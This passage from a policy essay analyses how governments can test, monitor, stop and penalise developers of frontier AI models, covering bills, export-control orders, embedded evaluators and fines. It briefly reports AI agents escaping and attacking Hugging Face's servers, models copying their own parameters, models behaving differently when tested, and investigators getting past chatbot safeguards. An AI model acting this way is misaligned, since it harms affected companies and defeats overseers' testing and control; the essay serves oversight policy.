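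In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments can reasonably review such models but wants them to publish the thresholds and time limits. She notes that export-control rules have long stated the encryption strength at which they apply, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy, arguing that there is not yet much to hide and that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on attacks and defences that it would want to keep private anyway.

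That defence works for a review meant to help the government protect its own networks, but much less well for a red line, because companies and courts need to know where the line is. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models on them, but they could publish the threshold without revealing the questions.

British testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so it did not lose access to OpenAI's models for long, if at all. But because it needs a company's permission for each test, it has a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

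Two bills would make testing compulsory. Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the job to the NSA. The table compares both bills with the executive order and is based on Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

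| | Executive order | AI Safety Board bill | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who gets access? | Federal agencies | The new board | The NSA |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least 45 days before release | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| What happened to it? | In force | Blocked on 29 September 2026 | Introduced on 10 November 2026 and sent to committee |

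Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, explains that Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. The episode therefore doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

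Gottheimer and Lawler's bill addresses Cruz's concern about official power in an unusual way. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would keep an agency from blocking a model just by being slow. But the exception could also reward a developer for handing over its documents late and disorganized, so the deadline should be counted only from when the agency has everything it needs.

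### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a tester gives a model *n* tasks and it fails none of them. If the true chance of failure on each task is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

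A run of 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million such trials. Even that failure rate may not be reassuring, because a model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail about 100 times a day.

Three million trials in 45 days is about 46 a minute, which is easy if each trial is a short question and a computer marks the answers. Testing agents is much harder. If each task took eight hours, the tester would have to run about 22,000 copies of the model around the clock. If a person needed ten minutes to check each result, checking would take about 2,000 people working full time for all 45 days.

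The trials must also be independent. If a tester's 300 prompts are 30 requests, each in ten slightly different wordings, and all ten wordings pass or fail together, there are only 30 trials and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Agents that can exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July, don't provide independent trials either.

A test that finds no dangerous behaviour is evidence only about conditions like those in the test. In actual use, customers connect models to their own software and leave agents running for days, and attackers change their approach after each refusal. If a model refuses 300 blunt questions about explosives, that shows only how it responds to blunt questions. An earlier bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers models that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance, which would require testers to look beyond the version on sale. Models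 may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

A low success rate can be misleading evidence that a model is within a capability limit. If a model completes an attack only once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who can try 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A legislator who writes a red line around what a model "can" do therefore has to specify how many attempts the tester gets.

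Tests are much better at proving a danger exists than at ruling one out. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got around the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Each supplied usable information for an attack in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). A single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. But the office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, so it could not estimate how often the safeguards fail or rank the companies.

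No number of trials of this kind could check the invented developer's estimate that waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.1%. For that estimate, each release is one trial, so the developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to support the lower figure. The estimate has to come from an argument that combines the results of smaller tests, and that argument could be wrong even if every result is right. Such tests could check whether the model can plan an attack, whether its safeguards hold, and whether monitors would notice.

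Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, measures how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled human, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It reported in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. When the strongest models all score near the top of a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which is more dangerous. An incident of a kind that the tests had supposedly ruled out would be a worse sign.

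### Why internal use matters as much as release

The executive order and both bills tie their deadlines to a model's release or deployment, but a model can do harm long before the public gets it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Developers also use new models internally to write code and run experiments, with access to valuable systems. A thief who copies an unreleased model may get it without the safeguards that customers would face.

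Suppose the hypothetical developer finishes training a model on 1 January and plans to release it on 30 June. Under a rule that gives the government access 45 days before release, the first official test could come as late as 16 May. By then the company could have used the model for 135 days, including to build its successor. If it kept the model for its own research and never released it, a duty tied to release would never apply.

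California has made a start with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the developers do the assessing, so the state learns about the dangers they have looked for and found.

Legislators could require government tests before any internal use, but developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and waiting 45 days for each would nearly halt research. It would be less disruptive to test a model when it first gets broad access to the company's systems and to keep checking it afterwards. Senator Maria Cantwell's legislative framework, published on 7 October, proposes something similar. MeriTalk reports that it calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for independent audits before release.

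### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works at the company can watch what happens between tests. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September commitment, under which embedded evaluators verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. They could notice, for example, that engineers had switched off a monitor to save time, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

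Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have this access, according to *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico. They can't see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can have METR redact information in a few predefined categories.

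OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced to. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less.

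Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Anthropic could also end METR's access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

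This is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but evaluators without authority can still make a breach harder to hide. If they raised the chance of discovering a broken promise from one in four to one in two, the loss of reputation needed to hold the hypothetical developer to its promise would fall from $16 billion to $8 billion. Evaluators can only have this effect if they can publish their findings before the release.

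Funding evaluators is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits that raise their own money avoid this conflict, but may not be able to afford enough staff. A central fund that pays evaluators whom the company does not choose, as in Gujarat, would work here too.

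A failure would be easiest to spot if evaluators had to publish a list of everything they asked for and did not get. A sudden rise in refused requests before a release would be a warning, as would an evaluator's contract ending early. Without such a list, a short, reassuring report could mean that the evaluators found no problems or that they saw very little.

### Which incidents a company has to report

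Incident reports describe what went wrong in practice, including dangers that no tester had thought of. They usually cost far less than large-scale testing, but they come late. Warner made this objection to a bipartisan bill that Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar support, saying that much of it focuses on disclosure after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he told Reuters in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He is clearly right about catastrophes, but reports of smaller failures can still reveal a problem before it causes a large one, provided the law requires companies to report them.

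The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Warner's bill would give developers 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Cantwell's framework would require them to report any loss of control over autonomous agents, while California's narrower rule might not cover an escape that hurt nobody.

EU law leaves room for a similar dispute. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. On a narrow reading, agents that escape and break into another company's servers have not caused a serious incident unless the damage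 is serious enough. A broader reading is supported by the EU's code of practice for these developers, under which they should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company. But the code is voluntary, so a developer that has not signed it could argue for the narrow reading.

A broad definition also has drawbacks. If developers had to report every agent that ignored an instruction, officials would receive thousands of trivial reports and might miss the important one. A sensible compromise would require developers to report immediately whenever an agent enters a system without permission or gets out of its test environment, even if nobody is hurt, and to report the number of lesser failures periodically.

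A company that reports no incidents may have had none, hidden them or failed to notice them, as OpenAI did at first in July. A regulator can estimate how many incidents it is missing by also collecting reports from victims and cloud providers. Suppose developers report 20 incidents, outsiders report 15, and five appear on both lists. The developers have reported a third of the incidents that outsiders know about. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 60, and half of them appear on neither list. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Publicity probably breaks that assumption by prompting both sides to report the same cases, in which case the true total would be higher.

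### Employees who come forward

An employee can reveal what the other evidence leaves out, such as a manager's order to skip a test or an incident report that omits the worst part. The *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings concerned this kind of information. The state can obtain it with very little effort or expense, but the employee takes most of the risk, because speaking up may end their career.

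OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026 shows how hard these cases are to judge. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Developers have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help an attacker, so a law can't protect every disclosure to everybody. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear could weaken oversight even if OpenAI's account is correct.

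Legislators can reduce the conflict by specifying whom employees may safely talk to. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw such a danger might not qualify. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would also have protected AI employees who report wrongdoing and given auditors full access to a company's staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stronger regulation, sees signs that such protections and compulsory incident reports could win enough votes in the new Congress to override a veto.

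Even if whistleblowers are well protected, a regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether employees have nothing to report or are too frightened to speak. It could find out by surveying safety staff anonymously every year and interviewing those who leave. Boeing's internal survey found signs of undue pressure two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

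## Stopping a model and penalising the developer

An official who learns that a developer has broken a rule can order it to stop, penalise it, or both. A penalty gives other developers a reason to obey, but only a stop order can prevent harm from a model that is already running. Companies worry about stop orders more than most other powers because a mistaken one can cost them billions of dollars in a few weeks.

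The most detailed American version of this power is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a US House bill written by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The table compares it with two proposals from Anthropic, negotiations in the Senate, the EU's AI Act, and the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, the only real case so far. It leaves out a proposal OpenAI made the same month, because the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release.

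| | Who can stop a model? | On what proof? | How fast? | What appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary view that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | At once, for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 | A hearing in the department, and a court after a final order |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or an evaluation that finds a significant risk | Quickly if the danger is imminent | Expedited court review |
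| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or severe injuries | When the judge rules | A judge decides before the stop |
| Senate talks | The government | That the model is unsafe | Undecided | Federal court |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | No set timetable | EU courts |
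| Export-control order (June) | The Commerce Secretary | None published | The same evening | Very limited |

### Orders from the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use, so he could act before a model's release. An order could also be narrow. It might apply only to certain users or purposes, or only until the company added a particular safeguard. The process has four steps:

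1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.
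4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The first three steps all take place inside one department, and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, so a mistaken order could stand for 45 days without any independent check. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about the order within three days, but would not have to publish it. A second provisional order would need materially different facts, so the Secretary couldn't simply renew the first.

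An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making small changes. But the power applies only to models above a threshold of training compute, which the bill allows officials to raise but not lower. An order therefore could not stop a small model that was dangerous in its own right.

The bill's routine oversight could also allow a model's release when delaying it would be better. Licensed evaluators would check whether a developer's precautions are acceptable, which the bill defines as adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Releasing the invented developer's model immediately would do $15 billion of harm on average. If the model's benefits were worth $20 billion, an evaluator could approve the release, even though a delay costing $5 billion would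 prevent $10 billion of that harm. This is because the definition compares releasing the model with never releasing it, and not with releasing it later.

The bill's future is uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's rewrite, which Obernolte has not endorsed, would preserve stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues write that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

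### A judge instead of a Secretary

Anthropic's June framework offers legislators several options. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or received too little access. It could also act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The agency might then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

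The framework suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for these remedies and might not be allowed to rely on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, the agency could impose a stop that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in October is narrower. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce officials who decided that a model posed an imminent risk would have to ask a federal judge to shut it down, and no other agency could halt a model independently. The harm threshold resembles the one in SB 53, but the danger must also be imminent, whereas the June framework required only a significant risk.

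AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override some state laws. In June, Anthropic said states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so whether the company has changed its position depends on how strong one thinks its draft is.

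There is a good argument for involving a judge, although Anthropic has an interest in limiting a power that officials might use against it. A cabinet secretary answers to a president who may have a quarrel with the company. The Trump administration, for example, had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it stopped the company's models. A judge with a secure job has less reason to punish or favour one developer.

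Courts can also act quickly, since American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But a judge can act only after somebody brings a case. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which is as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't let the evaluator stop a model, which removes the risk that the evaluator will stop one by mistake. Such evaluations could still inform officials and customers. In Gujarat, however, accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that the regulator was likely to close.

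### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill based on a *duty of care*, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This could help with the information gap, because an official could demand evidence from a company before being able to prove that its model was dangerous.

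The government would also have been able to block the release of certain models, and companies could have challenged its decisions in court. But Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not settled how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts. The disagreement over testing is harder to settle by compromise than it may seem, because whoever runs the tests largely decides when the government has grounds to block a release.

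Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, around 10 September, that the senators were again divided over how far to go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so his committee could not take it up before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He had cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

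The senators never published a text, so outsiders can't tell how close they came. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats will then control the committees but will still need Republican votes to pass a bill, so they will probably face the same disagreement about testing.

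### What the EU can already do

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine.

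This power suits dangers that build up over months better than emergencies, because the AI Act sets no timetable for a rapid stop. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission might therefore have no power over a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack until the company sold it or built it into a product.

### The models that went offline in June

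At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Complying meant disabling both models for all customers, as Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). By midnight, both models were offline worldwide.

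The government had used export-control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

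About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. General access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

Export controls were a poor tool for this job. They sort users by nationality, which has little to do with danger. Under the order, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using the models, but a Canadian hospital's security team could not. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have helped fix the problem. It would have done little if the danger had come from the models acting on their own, because American staff could have kept running them inside the company.

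Export-control law was a bad fit. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), argue that rules designed for discrete transfers between known parties are "ill-suited" to systems that produce unlimited outputs for users around the world. The R Street Institute, another think tank sceptical of regulation, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That objection is weaker in this case, because Anthropic ran the models for its customers and could switch them off. It would be much stronger for an open-weight model, which thousands of people may already have copied.

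The procedure was also poor. The letter gave no specific reason for the order, although Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around a model's protections. Export-control law largely exempts such decisions from ordinary court review, so the company had little hope of a quick appeal. Outsiders still can't judge whether the stop was justified. The new safeguards suggest there was something to fix, but Anthropic might have added them just to get its models back.

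The case shows that the state can stop a frontier model within hours if the developer hosts it and cooperates. Some members of Congress want to keep this possible by requiring certain companies to have a "kill switch", the Associated Press reports. The case also shows that a government without a dedicated power to stop models may improvise one, so opponents of regulation can't assume that blocking a statute will prevent officials from stopping a model. They might prefer a law that requires reasons, deadlines and a hearing. Anthropic responded to the order by calling for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

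The FRONTIER Act would partly prevent a repeat. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as espionage, could still try to use export controls.

### A wrongful stop or a late one

Officials with the power to stop a model will sometimes stop one that is safe, and sometimes wait too long to stop one that isn't. A higher standard of proof means fewer wrongful stops and more late ones.

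Suppose an official receives a warning about the hypothetical developer's model. Stopping the model for 45 days would cost $5 billion, and would prevent a $5 trillion catastrophe if the warning is true. On average, the stop is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the warning is true. However, an official who acted on 1,000 warnings just above that level would be wrong about 999 times, at a cost of almost $5 trillion. Companies and their customers would turn against the law long before then. Officials could also use such weak evidence as a pretext to punish a company they disliked.

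Near the legal threshold for catastrophe, where the worst likely outcome is $1 billion in property damage, a $5 billion shutdown does more harm than it prevents, even if the warning is certain to be true. But if the official could remove most of the danger by blocking one feature for unverified users, at a cost of $50 million, that order would be worthwhile even if the warning had only a 5% chance of being true. The power to restrict part of a model's use may therefore be more useful in practice than the power to turn it off.

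Shorter stops also reduce the cost of mistakes. At $5 billion for 45 days, each day costs about $111 million. If the Secretary could still act at once but a judge had to confirm the provisional order within a week, a wrongful order would cost less than $800 million before anyone outside the department reviewed it. Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's provisional order and add the deadline for court approval that Anthropic suggested in June. It would make sense to require little proof for a stop of a few days and much more for one that lasts months.

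### What "imminent" leaves out

Most emergency powers require an imminent danger, with good reason. Without that test, an official could halt almost any model on the ground that something terrible might happen one day. Supporters of the test can also argue that ordinary rules should deal with slower dangers.

But a serious risk may never look imminent. If the invented developer's model has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe over three years of use, the chance in any given week is about 0.002%. If the industry released 20 such models and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 6%. An official might not be able to stop any of them, because no single model would pose an imminent danger.

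Other dangers can become imminent only when a stop would no longer help. A model might give someone the crucial advice for making a biological weapon a year before the attack, and withdrawing the model the day before would not prevent it. Loss of control could also develop gradually. A company might give its agents more access each month, let them write more of their successors' code, and check less of their work. If a disaster were a few days away by the time anyone noticed, the developer might no longer be able to obey a stop order.

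The effect of "imminent" also depends on what has to be imminent. Anthropic's draft, as Business Today describes it, requires an imminent danger of causing the harm. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the *risk* to exist now, even if the harm is years away. The Secretary could then act against the hypothetical model as long as 0.3% counts as a material risk. A court that gave "imminent" its everyday meaning would probably rule that he couldn't. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence, preferably before an emergency.

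The bill's ordinary rules may not fill the gap. If an evaluator recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the corrections, but leaves officials to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. If those regulations turned out weak, the government would have few options between a recommendation and an emergency order. A second, slower power could let an agency restrict a model that poses a serious but distant danger, after notice to the developer and a full court hearing.

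### The fine that deters

Fines have one great advantage over the damages a court awards after a catastrophe, because the developer pays for breaking the rule whether or not anybody gets hurt. It could pay a fine of several billion dollars, but never for $5 trillion of damage.

Releasing the model early leaves the hypothetical developer's shareholders $4 billion better off. If a law forbids the early release, and the regulator detects a fraction *p* of breaches, a fine *F* removes the gain only if

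*pF* ≥ $4 billion.

If the regulator catches every breach, the fine must be at least $4 billion, which is 10% of the developer's $40 billion turnover. If it catches half, the fine must be at least $8 billion, which is 20% of turnover.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover comes to $1.2 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the developer would expect to pay $600 million and would still come out $3.4 billion ahead. Even if the Commission caught every breach, the developer would gain $2.8 billion. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for banned uses of AI, which would also be too little. EU competition law allows 10%, which would be just enough if detection were certain.

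American proposals rely more on daily fines. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each breach of its reporting and evaluation duties. At that rate, a single breach would have to continue for 4,000 days, or about 11 years, before the fine reached $4 billion. Several simultaneous breaches would shorten that time, but it would take a great many to reach $4 billion quickly.

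These figures overstate the necessary fine if getting caught also damages the developer's reputation. If a public finding reduced the developer's value by 0.5%, or $2.5 billion, a fine of $5.5 billion would be enough at a one-in-two chance of detection. Raising the chance of detection from half to three quarters would also cut the necessary fine, from $8 billion to about $5.3 billion before counting any loss of reputation. Paying for more inspectors may be politically easier than fining a company a fifth of its turnover.

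Very large fines can deter lawful releases when regulators make mistakes. If a regulator wrongly fined one lawful release in 20, an $8 billion fine would add $400 million to the expected cost of every lawful release. Developers might then delay useful models or keep them off the market. Fines on this scale therefore suit clear breaches, such as skipping a required test or ignoring a waiting period, much better than errors in predicting how a model will behave, which even a careful developer can make.

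Legislators also need to choose what to base the fine on. A percentage of revenue, like a revenue threshold, misses start-ups with no sales. Anthropic's framework would tie penalties to global revenue and increase them for repeated violations. The increase might deter a company from filing its reports late every year, but a single release of a catastrophic model could do the harm before any increase applied.

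### Stop orders, licences and prison

A stop order lowers the fine needed to deter a breach by cutting off the developer's gain. Suppose the required delay is 90 days, and the $4 billion gain from skipping it builds up at an even rate of about $44 million a day. If the regulator stops the model after 10 days, the developer keeps only about $444 million. If the regulator catches half of all breaches and stops each of those after 10 days, the fine needed for deterrence falls from $8 billion to about $4.4 billion. It doesn't fall further because the developer keeps the whole gain from undetected breaches.

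The order also has to be expensive to ignore. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. That is less than a quarter of what the developer gains each day from an early release, so the penalty would not be enough by itself. But the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction without having to show irreparable harm, and a company that defied the court would face much more serious consequences than a daily fine.

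Losing a licence would be a far larger threat. If the developer could not operate for 90 days, it would lose almost $10 billion in revenue. But hospitals, businesses and government agencies that relied on its models would suffer too, so the regulator might hesitate to suspend the licence and the developer might not believe the threat. A more credible threat would be to refuse permission for the next model while letting existing ones keep running, as Anthropic's June framework suggests. This would hurt the developer's prospects without cutting off its customers.

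The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, which is much weaker than requiring a licence. They would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day ($3.65 million a year). The bill gives officials no general power to refuse a properly completed registration on the ground that the developer is unsafe.

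Fines and lost licences fall mainly on shareholders, many of whom had no say in the decision. An executive who approved the early release might own shares that rose because of it, and might have left the company before the regulator imposed the fine. Personal liability would penalise the executive directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed somebody else to do so, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. But an executive who released the model before the Secretary issued an order would not commit this crime.

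Financial regulation offers a way to penalise earlier decisions. Since 2002, the heads of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false one can face up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic's framework, which borrows part of this idea, would require a developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework and certify each year that it had complied, but a material misrepresentation would bring only civil penalties.

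Criminal liability that depended on what executives knew could, like the threat of a lawsuit, discourage a company from looking for dangers. It could also drive careful people out of safety jobs if prosecutors could charge them for an honest forecast that proved wrong. A certificate limited to checkable facts would avoid much of both problems. Before a release, for example, an executive might have to certify that the company had run every required test and given the full results to the regulator. Prosecutors would find it much easier to prove that the executive had lied about a test than that he had known a model would escape.

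## Building a regulator that can do the work

To issue a stop order, a regulator has to know more about a model than its developer chooses to disclose. No existing body has everything this requires. The regulator needs staff who can test frontier models, computing power to run the tests, and a legal right to see the model and its records. It also needs funding that doesn't depend on yearly budget negotiations, and enough independence to displease both the industry and the government of the day.

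| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | New York's RAISE Act office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus part of a loan | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | A share of the European Commission's budget | Fees from large developers |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 140 planned at its launch in 2024, many of them not testers | No track record before 2027 |
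| Right to test models | None | None | Yes, once a model is on the EU market | None |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Yes, through the Commission | None |
| Who controls it | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | British ministers | The Commission | The state's financial regulator |

Mint's *AI oversight* calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out an extra £120 million. Estimates put UK AISI's funding at almost six to about eight times CAISI's, depending on whether they count a two-year loan that CAISI received on top of its annual $10 million.

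Britain has funded UK AISI but has not given it legal powers. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can still decline. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers, but its staff also include lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI.

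New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, help pay for it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Putting the office in a financial regulator is sensible, since the regulator already reviews confidential records and charges companies for their own supervision. But the office can't require a model to be tested before release, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

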